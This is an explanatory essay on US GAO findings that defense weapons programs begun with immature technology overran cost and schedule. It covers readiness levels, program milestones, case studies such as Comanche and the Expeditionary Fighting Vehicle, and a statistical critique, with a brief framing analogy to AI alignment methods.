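# GAO's findings on weapons programs started with immature technology, and whether they apply to AI alignment methods

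## What is technology readiness, and when does a weapons program start?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has argued since the late 1990s that the Department of Defense commits to new weapons too early. According to GAO, programs cost more and take longer than planned when they begin before anyone has shown that their key technologies work in realistic conditions. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) makes this case at length and says that programs that start this way rarely finish on time and within budget.

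A lot of money depends on whether they are right. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts planned spending on the department's costliest weapons at more than $2.4 trillion. The largest programs now expect to take an average of just over 12 years from program start to a first usable capability, excluding six programs that currently have no delivery date. If early starts cause part of the cost and delay, the department could avoid that part by waiting for the technology. Waiting would save less if ambitious weapons tend both to need new technology and to overrun for other reasons.

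An AI alignment method is a training or monitoring technique meant to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. A developer who relies on such a method after seeing it work only in laboratory tests is in roughly the same position as a program manager with a promising but unproven sensor, so the weapons finding might also apply to alignment methods.

### GAO's annual assessments

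GAO has assessed the department's major weapons programs every year since 2003, and a federal statute now requires these assessments through 2029. The 24th assessment, of July 2026, covers 104 programs, of which 75 are major defense acquisition programs (MDAPs), the legal category for the most expensive weapons. A program is an MDAP if the department expects to spend more than $1 billion on research and development or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, both in fiscal year 2024 dollars, or if the Secretary of Defense designates it as one.

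Another 23 programs use the middle tier of acquisition (MTA), a faster route meant to prototype or field a system within five years. The law excludes MTA programs from the MDAP category regardless of cost, though 14 of the 23 were expensive enough to qualify. The remaining six are future programs that the department has not formally started.

GAO gets much of its data from the Defense Department itself. It takes costs mainly from the department's internal acquisition reports and sends program offices a questionnaire about schedules, technology and development practices. It checks the answers against program documents and interviews. The data don't cover classified programs. They also don't cover the Missile Defense Agency's systems, which lack the long-term cost and schedule baselines needed to measure their progress.

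### The nine readiness levels

GAO looks only at a weapon's critical technologies. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines these as technologies that are new or novel, or used in a new or novel way, and that the system needs to meet its performance requirements within its planned cost and schedule. They can be hardware, software or processes. An old technology can become critical again. A component with a long record in one setting may need new proof that it works when its form changes or it moves to a harsher environment.

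Technology readiness levels, or TRLs, measure how mature these technologies are. A NASA researcher devised the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, but NASA did not formally define them until 1989. The current scale runs from 1 to 9. A technology moves up by passing more demanding demonstrations, in which both the item being tested and the test setting are more realistic.

In 1999 GAO explained the scale using a hypothetical aircraft radio. The table shows GAO's example next to a paraphrase of the standard definitions. The example has no separate stages for levels 1, 2 and 4.

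| TRL | What the developers have shown | The radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles, in paper studies | Someone has the idea for a new radio |
| 2 | A possible application, still speculative | As above |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory tests support separate elements | Studies and tests of single elements, such as a circuit, back up the idea |
| 4 | Basic components work together in a rough laboratory setup | No stage given |
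| 5 | Components work together in a simulated environment, with fairly realistic supporting elements | Engineers connect and test hand-built versions of all the basic elements, wired by hand on plywood |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment | A generic model works in the laboratory |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system works in an operational environment | The components, in a case resembling the final design, work aboard a surrogate for the intended aircraft |
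| 8 | The finished technology works under expected conditions | The final radio works in the cockpit of the intended aircraft, alongside the equipment it must connect with |
| 9 | The finished technology works in actual missions | The radio operates successfully through several test missions |

A TRL measures what developers have already demonstrated, not how hard the remaining work will be. One technology at TRL 5 may be a year from completion and another ten years. Engineers have devised other scales to estimate this, including a five-level rating of how hard it will be to move a technology from its current TRL to the one a program needs.

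The scores also depend on who assigns them. For the 1999 study, GAO asked the managers of each technology to judge what level it had reached when it entered a program. For the 2026 assessment, it asked MTA program offices to report the levels of their own critical technologies. The managers and program offices know the hardware best, but they also have a stake in the answer, so they may rate it somewhat too high.

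### The step from TRL 6 to TRL 7

Most disputes about what counts as "mature" concern the step from TRL 6 to TRL 7. TRL 6 requires a demonstration in a relevant environment, meaning test conditions that reproduce the important stresses of real use, and a high-fidelity laboratory is enough. TRL 7 requires a demonstration in an operational environment, meaning the conditions of real use or a close surrogate, such as a test aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Levels in the DoD* describes this as a major step up.

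At TRL 6 the radio is still a generic model that could go into any number of aircraft. By TRL 7 its case and layout are close to the final design, so its makers have had to fit the parts into the space available. It is also tested in flight instead of in a laboratory, which exposes it to stresses from the aircraft and the weather that engineers may not have thought to reproduce. Unanticipated problems are therefore more likely to appear at TRL 7 than at TRL 6, and it matters a good deal whether a program finds them before or after it has committed to a design.

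GAO considers a technology immature if it is below TRL 7 when product development begins. The exception is satellite technologies, which GAO counts as mature at TRL 6 because a realistic demonstration would have to take place in space. For MDAPs, federal law requires only a demonstration in a relevant environment, which corresponds to TRL 6. A radar at TRL 6 can therefore satisfy the statute and still be counted as immature in GAO's figures.

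GAO has also stated its own threshold in different ways. It wrote in its 2020 guide that a technology is typically ready to move into a product at "at least a TRL 6 and preferably a TRL 7". Most of the leading commercial firms in the 1999 study wanted TRL 8 before they let a new technology into a product. The meaning of any statistic about "immature technology" therefore depends on the threshold used.

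The thresholds are also somewhat flexible. Defense officials who had worked with TRLs told GAO in 1999 that a program with a generous schedule and budget can sometimes accept a lower level, since the technology will have time to mature. They would ask for a higher level if the whole product depended on the technology.

### Milestones and the meaning of "program start"

A readiness level means little without a date, because almost every technology is immature at some point. GAO's interest is in the level at the moment of commitment, and the department's acquisition process offers more than one candidate for that moment. On the standard route for major weapons, senior officials decide at three milestones whether a program may proceed:

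- Milestone A opens a phase of technology maturation and risk reduction, in which developers work on the technologies and narrow down what the weapon will be.
- Milestone B opens engineering and manufacturing development, the detailed design and testing of a particular weapon. GAO's 2020 guide treats it as the official start of an acquisition program, with major commitments of resources.
- Milestone C opens production, typically at a low rate to begin with.

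Ships follow a different sequence. For them GAO treats the award of the detail design contract as roughly equivalent to the start of development.

In its later assessments, GAO generally treats Milestone B as the start of development, but in 1999 "program launch" meant an earlier point. The Department of Defense then launched a weapons program at the start of program definition and risk reduction. This point corresponds roughly to today's Milestone A and often fell in the middle of technology development. Engineering and manufacturing development started later, at what is now Milestone B. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which had adapted the TRL scale for weapons, considered TRL 6 an acceptable risk at program launch and TRL 7 acceptable at the start of engineering and manufacturing development.

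This makes the 1999 numbers harder to use. A sensor at TRL 4 at program launch might have reached TRL 7 by the time full development began, and a later GAO assessment would then have called it mature. The 1999 report's comparison with industry has the same problem. GAO scored commercial technologies when product development began and military ones at program launch, which usually came several years earlier in a product's life. Some of the difference in readiness between the two groups must come from that choice of dates.

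GAO knew about the mismatch and considered it part of the problem. Commercial firms finished developing technology before launching a product, and GAO urged the department to move its launch point to the same stage. The dispute over whether the department started programs too early was therefore partly about which point should count as the start.

### Three knowledge points

This advice rests on a simple model of product development that GAO had set out in a 1998 report. The model has three knowledge points. A developer reaches the first when it has shown that the available technology can meet the customer's requirements, the second when it has established that the design will perform as required, and the third when the product can be manufactured within its cost, schedule and quality targets.

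GAO found that successful firms acquired this knowledge in that order, settling the technology before product launch. An official at one firm called this "moving discovery to the left", meaning earlier in the timeline. The Department of Defense tended to pursue all three kinds of knowledge at once, so some engineers might still be working out whether a sensor could function while others designed the weapon around it.

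TRLs matter mainly at the first knowledge point, because they show the gap between what a technology has done and what the product needs it to do. Managers who find a gap can postpone the launch until the technology is ready, or relax the requirement and use older technology. If neither is possible, they can launch anyway and try to close the gap during development. GAO's claim is about programs that took this last option.

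### Measuring cost growth and schedule growth

To say that a program overran, one needs an original estimate to hold it to. GAO uses the first full estimate, generally the one made at Milestone B, as the baseline. It keeps that baseline even when the department later restructures the program, which prevents a new and higher estimate from erasing past growth. It also removes inflation by converting all costs to the dollars of a single year. Growth is then a percentage:

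growth = (current estimate − baseline) ÷ baseline × 100

Schedule growth uses the same formula, applied to months of development time. GAO counts these from program start to initial operational capability, the point at which some military units typically have the system and can operate and maintain it. The count can begin before Milestone B. A few programs have a separate, earlier start date, and for programs that began on the MTA route, GAO counts from the start of the MTA effort.

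"Cost" can mean several things. Development cost is what the department spends on research, development, test and evaluation, which budget documents shorten to RDT&E. Total acquisition cost adds procurement, the money for buying the finished weapons, along with some smaller items such as military construction. Unit cost is the total acquisition cost divided by the number of weapons the department plans to acquire. An invented aircraft program, with the smaller items left out, shows how far these measures can diverge:

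| | Baseline | Current estimate | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost (RDT&E) | $2.0 billion | $2.6 billion | 30% |
| Procurement cost | $8.0 billion | $7.4 billion | −7.5% |
| Total acquisition cost | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 0% |
| Number of aircraft | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Unit cost | $100 million | $125 million | 25% |
| Time to initial capability | 100 months | 120 months | 20% |

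Development in this case cost 30 percent more than planned. The department kept the total acquisition cost level by buying 20 fewer aircraft, each of which now costs a quarter more. Someone who looked only at the total would see no problem. Development cost is probably the most direct measure of the effects of immature technology, because that budget pays to finish the technology. But it is also the narrowest of the three measures and doesn't show how many weapons the military gets.

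Totals can mislead in real programs too. The 2026 assessment shows a 62 percent fall in the cost of the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle that had spent more than seven years in development, because the Army canceled it. GAO therefore left it out of its list of the year's largest decreases. The yearly totals for the whole portfolio can also mislead, since they often give the change since the previous assessment. A program that doubled in cost five years ago and has held steady since would show no growth on that measure.

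## What did GAO find in its 1999 study?

GAO based its 1999 argument on 23 technologies. Nineteen came from five weapons programs: the Comanche helicopter, the Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (BAT), the Airborne Laser, the Virginia-class submarine, and the Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, an armored troop carrier designed to cross open water at high speed. The other four were Ford's night vision, adaptive cruise control and voice-activated controls for cars, and Hughes's solar cell array for satellites. GAO also visited four other firms, including 3M and Motorola, to learn how they handled new technology, but the 23 include none of their technologies.

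GAO looked for companies with a reputation for developing advanced products quickly, and for a mix of weapons programs that had and had not run into trouble, so the sample was not random.

The managers scored the technologies in hindsight, looking back more than a decade in BAT's case. A manager whose sensor had caused years of delay may well have remembered it as less ready than it had seemed at the time. But officials' original judgments were not obviously better. When the Army launched Comanche, it rated the helicopter's infrared sensor, integrated avionics and helmet display as moderate risks. It had asked only for evidence that a research project existed and was on schedule. In retrospect, the program's officials put all three at TRL 3, which the Air Force Research Laboratory would have called a high risk.

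### Four products with results

The scores ran from TRL 2 to TRL 9. GAO could set them beside cost and schedule results for only four products:

| Product | Technologies, with TRL at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | Engine (5), rotor (5), infrared sensor (3), helmet display (3), integrated avionics (3) | 101% | 120% |
| BAT submunition | Acoustic sensor (2), infrared seeker (3), warhead (3), inertial measurement unit (3), data processors (3) | 88% | 62% |
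| Hughes HS-702 satellite | Solar cell array (6) | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | Adaptive cruise control (8), voice-activated controls (8) | None | None |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. But these are four results, not 23, and the two programs with overruns are military while the two without are commercial. Three of the weapons programs are missing because they had not been in product development long enough to have results. Ford's night vision is missing because Ford never put it in a car. The technology had reached TRL 8 but cost more than the company was willing to pay.

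A footnote to the table further weakens the Comanche row as evidence. According to GAO, the helicopter's cost and schedule had grown "for many reasons, of which technology immaturity is only one". The Army had also changed the program's scope, funding and pace to make it more affordable. So the 101 percent growth can't all be attributed to immature technology, and GAO didn't try to estimate how much of it could be.

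Comanche allows one comparison within a single program. The engine and rotor, at TRL 5, were the most mature of its five technologies at launch. They gave less trouble than the others and contributed little to the overruns. The infrared sensor and the avionics both started at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had passed TRL 5. The contractor was struggling to make the avionics modules work together within the size and weight limits. Changes in the Army's budget can't explain such a large difference between parts of the same aircraft. But this is only one helicopter, and an engine may be easier to finish than a new avionics system.

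The "None" entries for the commercial products leave out the years before product development began. Ford had voice control in early development by 1983, tied it to a particular vehicle in 1993, and admitted it to a Jaguar development program in 1995. The cars came out as 1999 models. Hughes had tested prototypes of its solar cells on the ground by 1985, which is TRL 6, but then waited almost ten years for the necessary materials, reactors and test equipment. It flew the cells on an existing satellite model before it began developing the HS-702. Neither company got from idea to product especially fast. Both did the slow work before product development, where delays cost more, and GAO acknowledged that this may not make a technology mature any sooner.

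### The BAT sensor and the submarine periscope

Two of the military cases illustrate GAO's findings most clearly. One was BAT, a small guided weapon that a larger missile would carry deep into enemy territory and release over armored vehicles. A contractor proposed the idea in 1985. The Army's leaders accepted it, drafted requirements and launched a program, with little or no review by the Army's own research organizations.

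The weapon depended on an acoustic sensor that would find tanks by the noise they made. When the program began, this sensor existed only in paper studies (TRL 2). Its developers still had to reduce the interfering noise, build microphones with enough range, and shrink the sensor to fit the delivery system. The Army had no other way to do the job, so the program manager couldn't fall back on an older technology.

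By 1991, when BAT entered engineering and manufacturing development, the sensor had reached TRL 5. The Army built the first prototype later, more than six years after the program launched. When technical problems arose, the manager could only extend the schedule and spend more. Program officials attributed the growth in cost and time at least partly to unknowns in the new technologies.

The contractor's original design for the inertial measurement unit, a navigation component, used a proven unit already in production. After the program launched, the contractor replaced it with a new quartz design. The program manager asked an Army research center to assess the new unit, and the center advised against it. The program eventually returned to existing technology. The mistake was much easier to undo than it would have been with the acoustic sensor, because a working alternative existed.

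The submarine case began with a similar gamble on a central component. A conventional periscope retracts into a space that runs through every deck, which largely determines where the control room goes. In 1988 the Navy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) saw that a "nonpenetrating" periscope could remove this constraint. It would put infrared and other sensors on a mast and send their images into the boat by cable. A submarine designed around such a mast would need drastic redesign if the mast failed.

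DARPA developed the mast before the Virginia-class program existed. Its developers tested it on land in 1991, which GAO counts as TRL 5, and the Navy took it to sea aboard the USS Memphis in 1992 and 1993. It became a requirement for the new submarine only in 1995. Program officials believed that knowing this much about key technologies helped them shorten the program definition phase by about 75 percent compared with earlier programs.

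They rated the periscope at TRL 9 after the sea trials because the system had worked in actual missions. A stricter rater might have chosen TRL 7, since the Memphis was a stand-in for a submarine that nobody had built yet. The difference hardly matters for the comparison with BAT, because Navy crews had used the periscope at sea before the Navy committed to it, while the Army committed to BAT's acoustic sensor before anyone had built one.

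The Navy also turned down a new technology for the same submarine. It had wanted a rubber-based system for ejecting torpedoes, which promised to be quieter, lighter and cheaper. When the material failed endurance tests, the Navy accepted slightly higher cost and weight and used the proven system from the older Seawolf class. Researchers could keep developing the new system, which the Navy then planned to install on the fourth boat.

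GAO examined only two of the Virginia-class submarine's technologies, one of which was the periscope. GAO warned that the submarine depended on several others whose outcomes it couldn't predict.

### What GAO recommended, and what the department replied

GAO's main recommendation was that the Department of Defense should commit to developing and producing a weapon only when its key technologies match the weapon's requirements and have reached a level equivalent to TRL 7. Research organizations would normally bring a technology to TRL 6 before handing it to a program office, and the program manager would bring it to TRL 7 before engineering and manufacturing development. The Air Force Research Laboratory already used these two thresholds to judge acceptable risk. GAO wanted the whole department to use TRLs or something similar, and program managers to have the power to refuse technology that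 wasn't ready.

The Defense Department generally agreed, and accepted that managers should make sure a technology has reached TRL 7 before it goes into a weapon. It said other things also matter in these decisions, such as the urgency of a threat and the cost of owning a weapon over its life. GAO did not dispute this.

The department and GAO did disagree about whether program managers could already reject immature technology. The department said they could, and GAO replied that it had found otherwise. Comanche's manager had worried that the sensor and avionics would not be ready in time, and had asked to relax the requirements. The officials in charge of the requirements thought him too risk averse and told GAO that they would not take no for an answer. They also rejected a more mature infrared sensor because it was heavier, though it might have performed well enough. GAO seems to have been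 right about this, at least for the programs it had looked at.

GAO's head told a Senate subcommittee the following April that the department's draft acquisition rules reflected the recommendations (Walker, 2000, *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions*). But he thought the real test would be whether officials applied them to individual programs, since they had often found reasons to make exceptions in the past.

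GAO has since marked all six of the report's recommendations as implemented. For the TRL 7 requirement, it cites only the department's general statement of agreement from 1999. In its note on another recommendation, GAO quotes the department's May 2003 policy, which required a technology to work "in a relevant environment or, preferably in an operational environment". The policy therefore required TRL 6 and only preferred TRL 7, a weaker standard than GAO had recommended.

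### What happened to the programs after 1999

Of the five weapons programs in the study, only the Virginia class produced a weapon that the military uses in anything like the numbers it planned.

None of the three programs with the least mature technologies entered service as planned. The Army canceled Comanche in 2004. In 2003, it stopped funding the missile meant to carry BAT, though it reused the munition in a laser-guided weapon for drones. The Air Force started the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down ballistic missiles, in 1996 with its two key technologies at TRLs 3 and 4. The aircraft destroyed a test missile in 2010, but the department ended the program soon afterward without fielding it. These outcomes fit GAO's warning but don't show that immature technology was the cause, since the department also cancels weapons when budgets shrink or needs change.

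The Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, one of GAO's good examples in 1999, is much harder to fit into this pattern. The Marine Corps wanted it to travel at 20 to 25 knots in the open ocean, which required a compact engine producing 2,700 horsepower. When naval researchers advised that the propulsion technology wasn't ready, officials postponed the program from 1991 to 1995. By then, a near-prototype engine had produced the required power. In early 1999 the program demonstrated an engine that also met the size and weight limits, which put it at TRL 7. The program had stayed within 15 percent of its development cost and schedule estimates.

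The program was already in trouble when the Marine Corps renamed it the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV) in 2003. GAO's *The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle Encountered Difficulties in Design Demonstration* (2006) found that its total cost had risen 45 percent, to $12.6 billion, since full development began in December 2000. The schedule had slipped four years. The Marine Corps had also lowered its reliability requirement from 70 hours of continuous operation to 43.5.

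Yet four of the vehicle's five critical technologies were mature when the program started in 1995. The fifth, a moving map for navigation, matured only after full development had begun, but GAO did not trace the vehicle's problems to it. The serious failures GAO described were in the main electronics unit, the hydraulics, and the bow flap, a panel that folds out to help lift the vehicle as it moves through the water.

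GAO's explanation was that the program had allowed too little time to prove the design as a whole. The plan gave development about three years. Officials held the critical design review, which commits a program to building full-scale prototypes, in January 2001, only a month after development began and before engineers had finished integrating the system. Tests of earlier prototypes continued for another three years, and the results forced changes to the new ones. The number of drawings completed, the usual measure of design progress, would not have given officials much warning. It had reached 84 percent by the review, close to the 90 percent that Walker had recommended to the Senate as a sign of a mature design.

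Some of the delay may have had other causes. Half of the four-year slip came from a single schedule revision in March 2005, which GAO attributes to a department budget decision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marines' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV)*, from March 2011, links the same revision to the failures in testing and to concerns about how the program was managed, though both explanations may be true.

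Later tests gave clearer evidence of problems with the design. In a 2006 assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service, the vehicles ran for an average of 4.5 hours between breakdowns. They completed 2 of 11 amphibious tests, 1 of 10 gunnery tests and none of the 3 land mobility tests. The prototypes were about 1,900 pounds too heavy to reach the intended speed in the water. In 2007 the Marines decided to repeat the whole development phase.

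In January 2011 the secretary of defense, Robert Gates, recommended canceling the vehicle. The department had spent more than $3 billion on it and expected to need another $12 billion. The Marine Corps commandant supported the decision, calling the vehicle "simply not affordable" on the budgets he expected (Amos 2011, *CMC Press Release on EFV Termination*). Gates also blamed its demanding requirements, which he said had led to technology problems, delays and higher costs.

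The Marine Corps waited four years for its engine, as GAO advised, and the vehicle still failed. A TRL describes one technology at a time. An engine at TRL 7 is weak evidence that a vehicle's steering, hydraulics and electronics will survive together in seawater, or that the finished vehicle will be light enough to skim across it. GAO's model includes a later check for this, since a developer must show at the second knowledge point that the whole design works. Mature technology is then one of several conditions for success, which is a weaker claim than the 1999 report's statement that it is "perhaps the most important determinant" of how a product turns out.

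The HS-702 satellite raises a similar problem. GAO recorded no cost growth or delay for it in July 1999, several months before the first one flew. Early HS-702 satellites then lost solar power in orbit faster than planned. The usual explanation is that the reflective panels that concentrated sunlight onto the solar cells clouded over.

The fault therefore seems to have been outside the technology whose history GAO traced. GAO described the new dual-junction cells, which Hughes had tested on the ground and then flown on an older satellite, and the reflectors were a separate addition. But GAO's table lists the technology as a "solar cell array", and a customer buying the satellite would have needed the whole array to work. The problem appeared only in orbit, so cost and schedule figures from development could not have shown it.

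The later record supports GAO's warning about starting with immature technology more than its promise of better results from mature technology. None of the three weapons programs that started with their key technologies at TRL 5 or below produced the weapon the department had planned. The programs GAO held up as good examples had mixed results. The Virginia class succeeded, the amphibious vehicle failed, and the satellite met its development targets but had a serious defect in use. The study covered few programs, and GAO chose them partly for how they were going, so it could establish that the problem deserved attention but not how much starting with immature technology usually hurts a program.

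## How much more do programs with immature technology overrun?

In 1999 GAO had cost and schedule results for only four products. Its annual assessments covered far more programs, and by 2005 it was comparing programs that had started development with every critical technology mature with those that had not. In three consecutive reports, development costs had grown about 30 percentage points more in the programs that started with immature technology.

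The figures come from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005, 2006 and 2007). A "mature start" means all of a program's critical technologies were mature when development began.

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs assessed | 54 | 52 | 62 |
| Share with a mature start | 15% | 10% | 16% |
| Development cost growth, mature starts | 9% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Development cost growth, immature starts | 41% | 34.9% | 32.3% |
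| Gap in percentage points | 32 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| Unit cost growth, mature starts | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Unit cost growth, immature starts | nearly 21% | nearly 27% | 30% |
| Average delay, mature starts | 7 months | not given | under 1 month |
| Average delay, immature starts | 13 months | not given | over 20 months |

In 2006 and 2007, GAO used its usual threshold of TRL 7 (TRL 6 for satellites). In 2005, it described the standard in words, saying that the technology had to work in its intended environment. In all three reports, GAO measured cost growth from the first full estimate.

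The gap in cost overruns hardly changes from year to year, but the gap in delays does. In 2005, schedules had grown by 9 percent for programs that started with mature technology and only slightly more, 13 percent, for those that started with immature technology. In 2007, the programs that started with mature technology were almost exactly on time, and the others were more than 20 months late.

### The mature group was tiny

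The groups behind these percentages were small. In 2006 GAO knew how mature the technology was at the start of development for 30 programs, so 10 percent means three programs. In 2007 it knew this for 37 programs, so 16 percent means six. The 2005 group had at most eight programs, because 15 percent of all 54 programs assessed is about eight, and some of the 54 had not yet started development.

The cost comparison may rest on even fewer programs. GAO had complete data on cost, schedule and quantity for only 26 programs in 2006. Their combined development costs had risen 37 percent, more than the average for either the mature or the immature group. An overall average can't be higher than the averages of both groups, so GAO must have compared a somewhat different set of programs or weighted them differently.

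Programs that started with mature technology did not become more common. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) put them at 12 percent of programs. Its count of individual technologies was less extreme. Of 356 critical technologies, 31 percent were fully mature when development started and another 23 percent were close to it. The remaining 164, or 46 percent, had at most demonstrated basic performance in a laboratory.

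The two counts differ because GAO classes a program as an immature start if even one of its technologies is unproven. A program with one unproven technology out of ten is grouped with a program in which all ten are unproven. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether overruns grow with the number of immature technologies or whether a single one is enough to cause them.

### How the averages depend on large programs

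GAO's headline averages give expensive programs more weight. If a $10 billion program overruns by 10 percent and a $1 billion program by 100 percent, the simple average is 55 percent, but the average weighted by cost is only 18 percent. The weighted average is a better guide to where the money went, while the simple average better shows what happens in a typical program.

The growth figure for programs that started development with immature technologies largely reflects two of them, the Joint Strike Fighter (now the F-35) and Future Combat Systems, an Army plan for a network of vehicles, sensors and munitions. In GAO's 2006 figures, these two were expected to cost $334 billion together, more than half of the $627 billion total for the 26 programs with complete data.

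In notes to the 2007 report, GAO gave the simple averages as well:

| 2007 report | Mature starts | Immature starts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost growth, weighted | 2.6% | 32.3% | 29.7 |
| Development cost growth, simple average | 7% | 56% | 49 |
| Unit cost growth, weighted | under 1% | 30% | about 30 |
| Unit cost growth, simple average | 21% | 31% | 10 |

When every program counts equally, the gap in development cost growth widens, but the finding about unit cost no longer holds. Some of the smaller programs with mature technology must have ended up with much more expensive weapons than planned, which barely shows in the weighted average. The simple averages for unit cost growth supported GAO's argument better in the two earlier reports. They were 0.68 percent for programs with mature technology and 25 percent for those with immature technology in the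 2005 report, and 2.8 percent and 19.8 percent in the 2006 report.

Unit cost is probably the less reliable measure here. It rises when the department buys fewer weapons, and 12 of the 27 programs with complete data in 2007 had cut their quantities. It is also sensitive to extreme cases. GAO calculated that unit costs had risen by about 39 percent across 26 of those programs, but by 90 percent with the 27th included, a precision-guided artillery shell called Excalibur.

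### What happens at the lower threshold

The Department of Defense, whose own policy required only TRL 6, objected to the TRL 7 standard in its comments on a draft of the 2006 report. GAO reran the comparison using TRL 6. The share of programs counted as starting with mature technology rose from 10 to 23 percent, or about seven out of 30. Development costs had grown by 18.8 percent for those programs, compared with 34.6 percent for programs that fell short of TRL 6.

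Programs that met the department's TRL 6 standard did better than those that didn't, but the gap was only about 16 percentage points, roughly half as large as with TRL 7. GAO concluded that the lower standard raised costs. It repeated the comparison in 2007, when 32 percent of programs met TRL 6. Their costs had grown by 8.4 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for programs that met TRL 7.

The results for both years agree in direction, which is some evidence that the step from TRL 6 to TRL 7 matters, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Growth among programs meeting the department's standard fell from 18.8 to 8.4 percent in a single year. This was probably because different programs were in the group, since the value of a TRL 6 demonstration is unlikely to have changed that much. The comparison between the two thresholds depends on the programs that met the lower standard but not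 the higher one, and there were only about four of these in 2006 and six in 2007.

### Unfinished programs and repeated ones

Many of these programs were still in development, so their final costs were unknown and the gap probably looked smaller than it would eventually be. In 2006 GAO traced 29 programs that had finished development or moved into production since 1998. Their development costs had risen by 28.3 percent in total. Only 8.5 points of this came before the average critical design review, about halfway through development, and 19.7 points came after it.

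At that time, 16 of the programs in the 2006 assessment had begun development but not yet held this review, and all 16 had started with immature technologies. If they followed the usual pattern, most of their cost growth was still to come. The three programs that started with mature technologies may also have had some growth ahead, but costs in the immature group could still grow more.

The three reports also cover many of the same programs, so they are not independent tests. At least 18 of the 27 programs with complete data in 2007 had been in the previous year's set of 26, and the Joint Strike Fighter and Future Combat Systems were in all three reports. The gap of about 30 points recurs in every report partly because many of the same programs were measured again a year later.

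The readiness ratings also have the same weakness as in 1999. Program offices supplied them, sometimes many years after the decision, and in most cases GAO did not validate them. Hindsight could have exaggerated the gap and generous ratings could have narrowed it, but the averages can't show which error was larger.

### Other comparisons with gaps as large

Mature technology is the first of GAO's three knowledge points, and GAO found similar differences at the second, a stable design at the design review. GAO generally considers a design stable if at least 90 percent of the engineering drawings are complete. In 2005, it found that programs with a stable design at their review had development costs rise by 6 percent and an average delay of 11 months, compared with 46 percent and 29 months for the others.

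GAO left three programs out of the stable group when it calculated these figures. Two were missile defense systems that had no baseline estimates for measuring growth. The third was the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, which GAO said had gone through significant design changes since 1986. The V-22's development costs had more than doubled, by GAO's 2006 calculation, and including it would have made the stable group look worse. GAO may have had good reason to treat it as a special case, but it seems that a test of stable designs should count a program whose design appeared stable and then had to change a great deal.

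In 2008 GAO drew attention to another factor, changes to performance requirements after development began. Sixty-three percent of the programs that supplied data had made such changes. Their costs had risen 72 percent, compared with 11 percent for programs that hadn't changed their requirements. This 61-point gap is about twice the one GAO had reported for technology maturity the year before. The 2008 report's summary no longer compares cost growth by technology maturity, though it still lists immature technology among the reasons for poor results.

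One can't add these gaps together, because the same program can be in the worse-performing group in all three comparisons. For example, a program that started with an unproven sensor may well have been late with its drawings and then changed its requirements when the sensor fell short.

### The 2020 statistical tests

The earlier reports compared averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) did report such tests, for 21 selected major programs. It identified three practices with a statistically significant link to better results, meaning a link too strong to put down easily to chance:

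| Practice | Unit cost growth, with and without the practice | Schedule growth, with and without the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a preliminary design review before development starts | −13.1% and 33.6% | 11.6% and 46.3% |
| Release at least 90% of design drawings by the critical design review | −5.5% and 45.1% | 10.3% and 50.3% |
| Test an integrated prototype of the whole system by the critical design review | No significant result listed | 13.3% and 43.2% |

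A preliminary design review checks that a proposed design is feasible. In programs that held one before starting development, weapons cost 13 percent less per unit than planned, while unit costs in the other programs rose by a third. The difference between programs with and without completed drawings was slightly larger.

All three practices concern the design of the whole weapon. The table does not include starting development with mature technologies, the practice GAO had promoted since 1999. It lists only practices that passed the test, so it does not show whether this one failed or GAO didn't test it.

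Even a failed test would be weak evidence against a link, because mature starts are so rare. Suppose that unit cost growth varied between programs with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is an invented figure but not an extreme one. If 3 of the 21 programs had mature starts, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be:

50 × √(1/3 + 1/18) ≈ 31 percentage points

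The gap would then have to reach about 65 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A real gap of 30 points, like the one in GAO's earlier reports, would usually go undetected. If the programs were split 10 and 11, a gap of about 46 points would be enough, so a practice's benefit is easier to detect when about half the programs follow it than when only a few do.

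The results that did pass need caution too. GAO called them a correlation, and the same well-run programs may have followed all three practices. Changes in quantity can also affect unit cost here, since a program that buys more of a weapon can often pay less for each one. The schedule results are mostly free of this problem, and they favor the same practices.

Still, with the 2020 results, GAO's best statistical support is for checking and testing the design as a whole. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle also went wrong at this stage, despite its mature engine. The main evidence for the narrower claim about technology readiness is still the comparison of averages from 2005 to 2007. The practices are connected, though, because engineers will struggle to test an integrated prototype if one of its critical components doesn't work yet.

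### What the gap would mean for a $10 billion program

Suppose the department expects to spend $10 billion on developing a new aircraft. If costs grew at the average rate for immature starts in the 2007 report, development would end up costing $13.23 billion. At the rate for mature starts it would cost $10.26 billion. The difference is $2.97 billion, in dollars adjusted for inflation. GAO's other comparisons give different amounts:

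| Comparison | Final cost, mature start | Final cost, immature start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, weighted | $10.90 billion | $14.10 billion | $3.20 billion |
| 2006, weighted | $10.48 billion | $13.49 billion | $3.01 billion |
| 2006, weighted, with TRL 6 as the threshold | $11.88 billion | $13.46 billion | $1.58 billion |
| 2007, weighted | $10.26 billion | $13.23 billion | $2.97 billion |
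| 2007, simple average | $10.70 billion | $15.60 billion | $4.90 billion |

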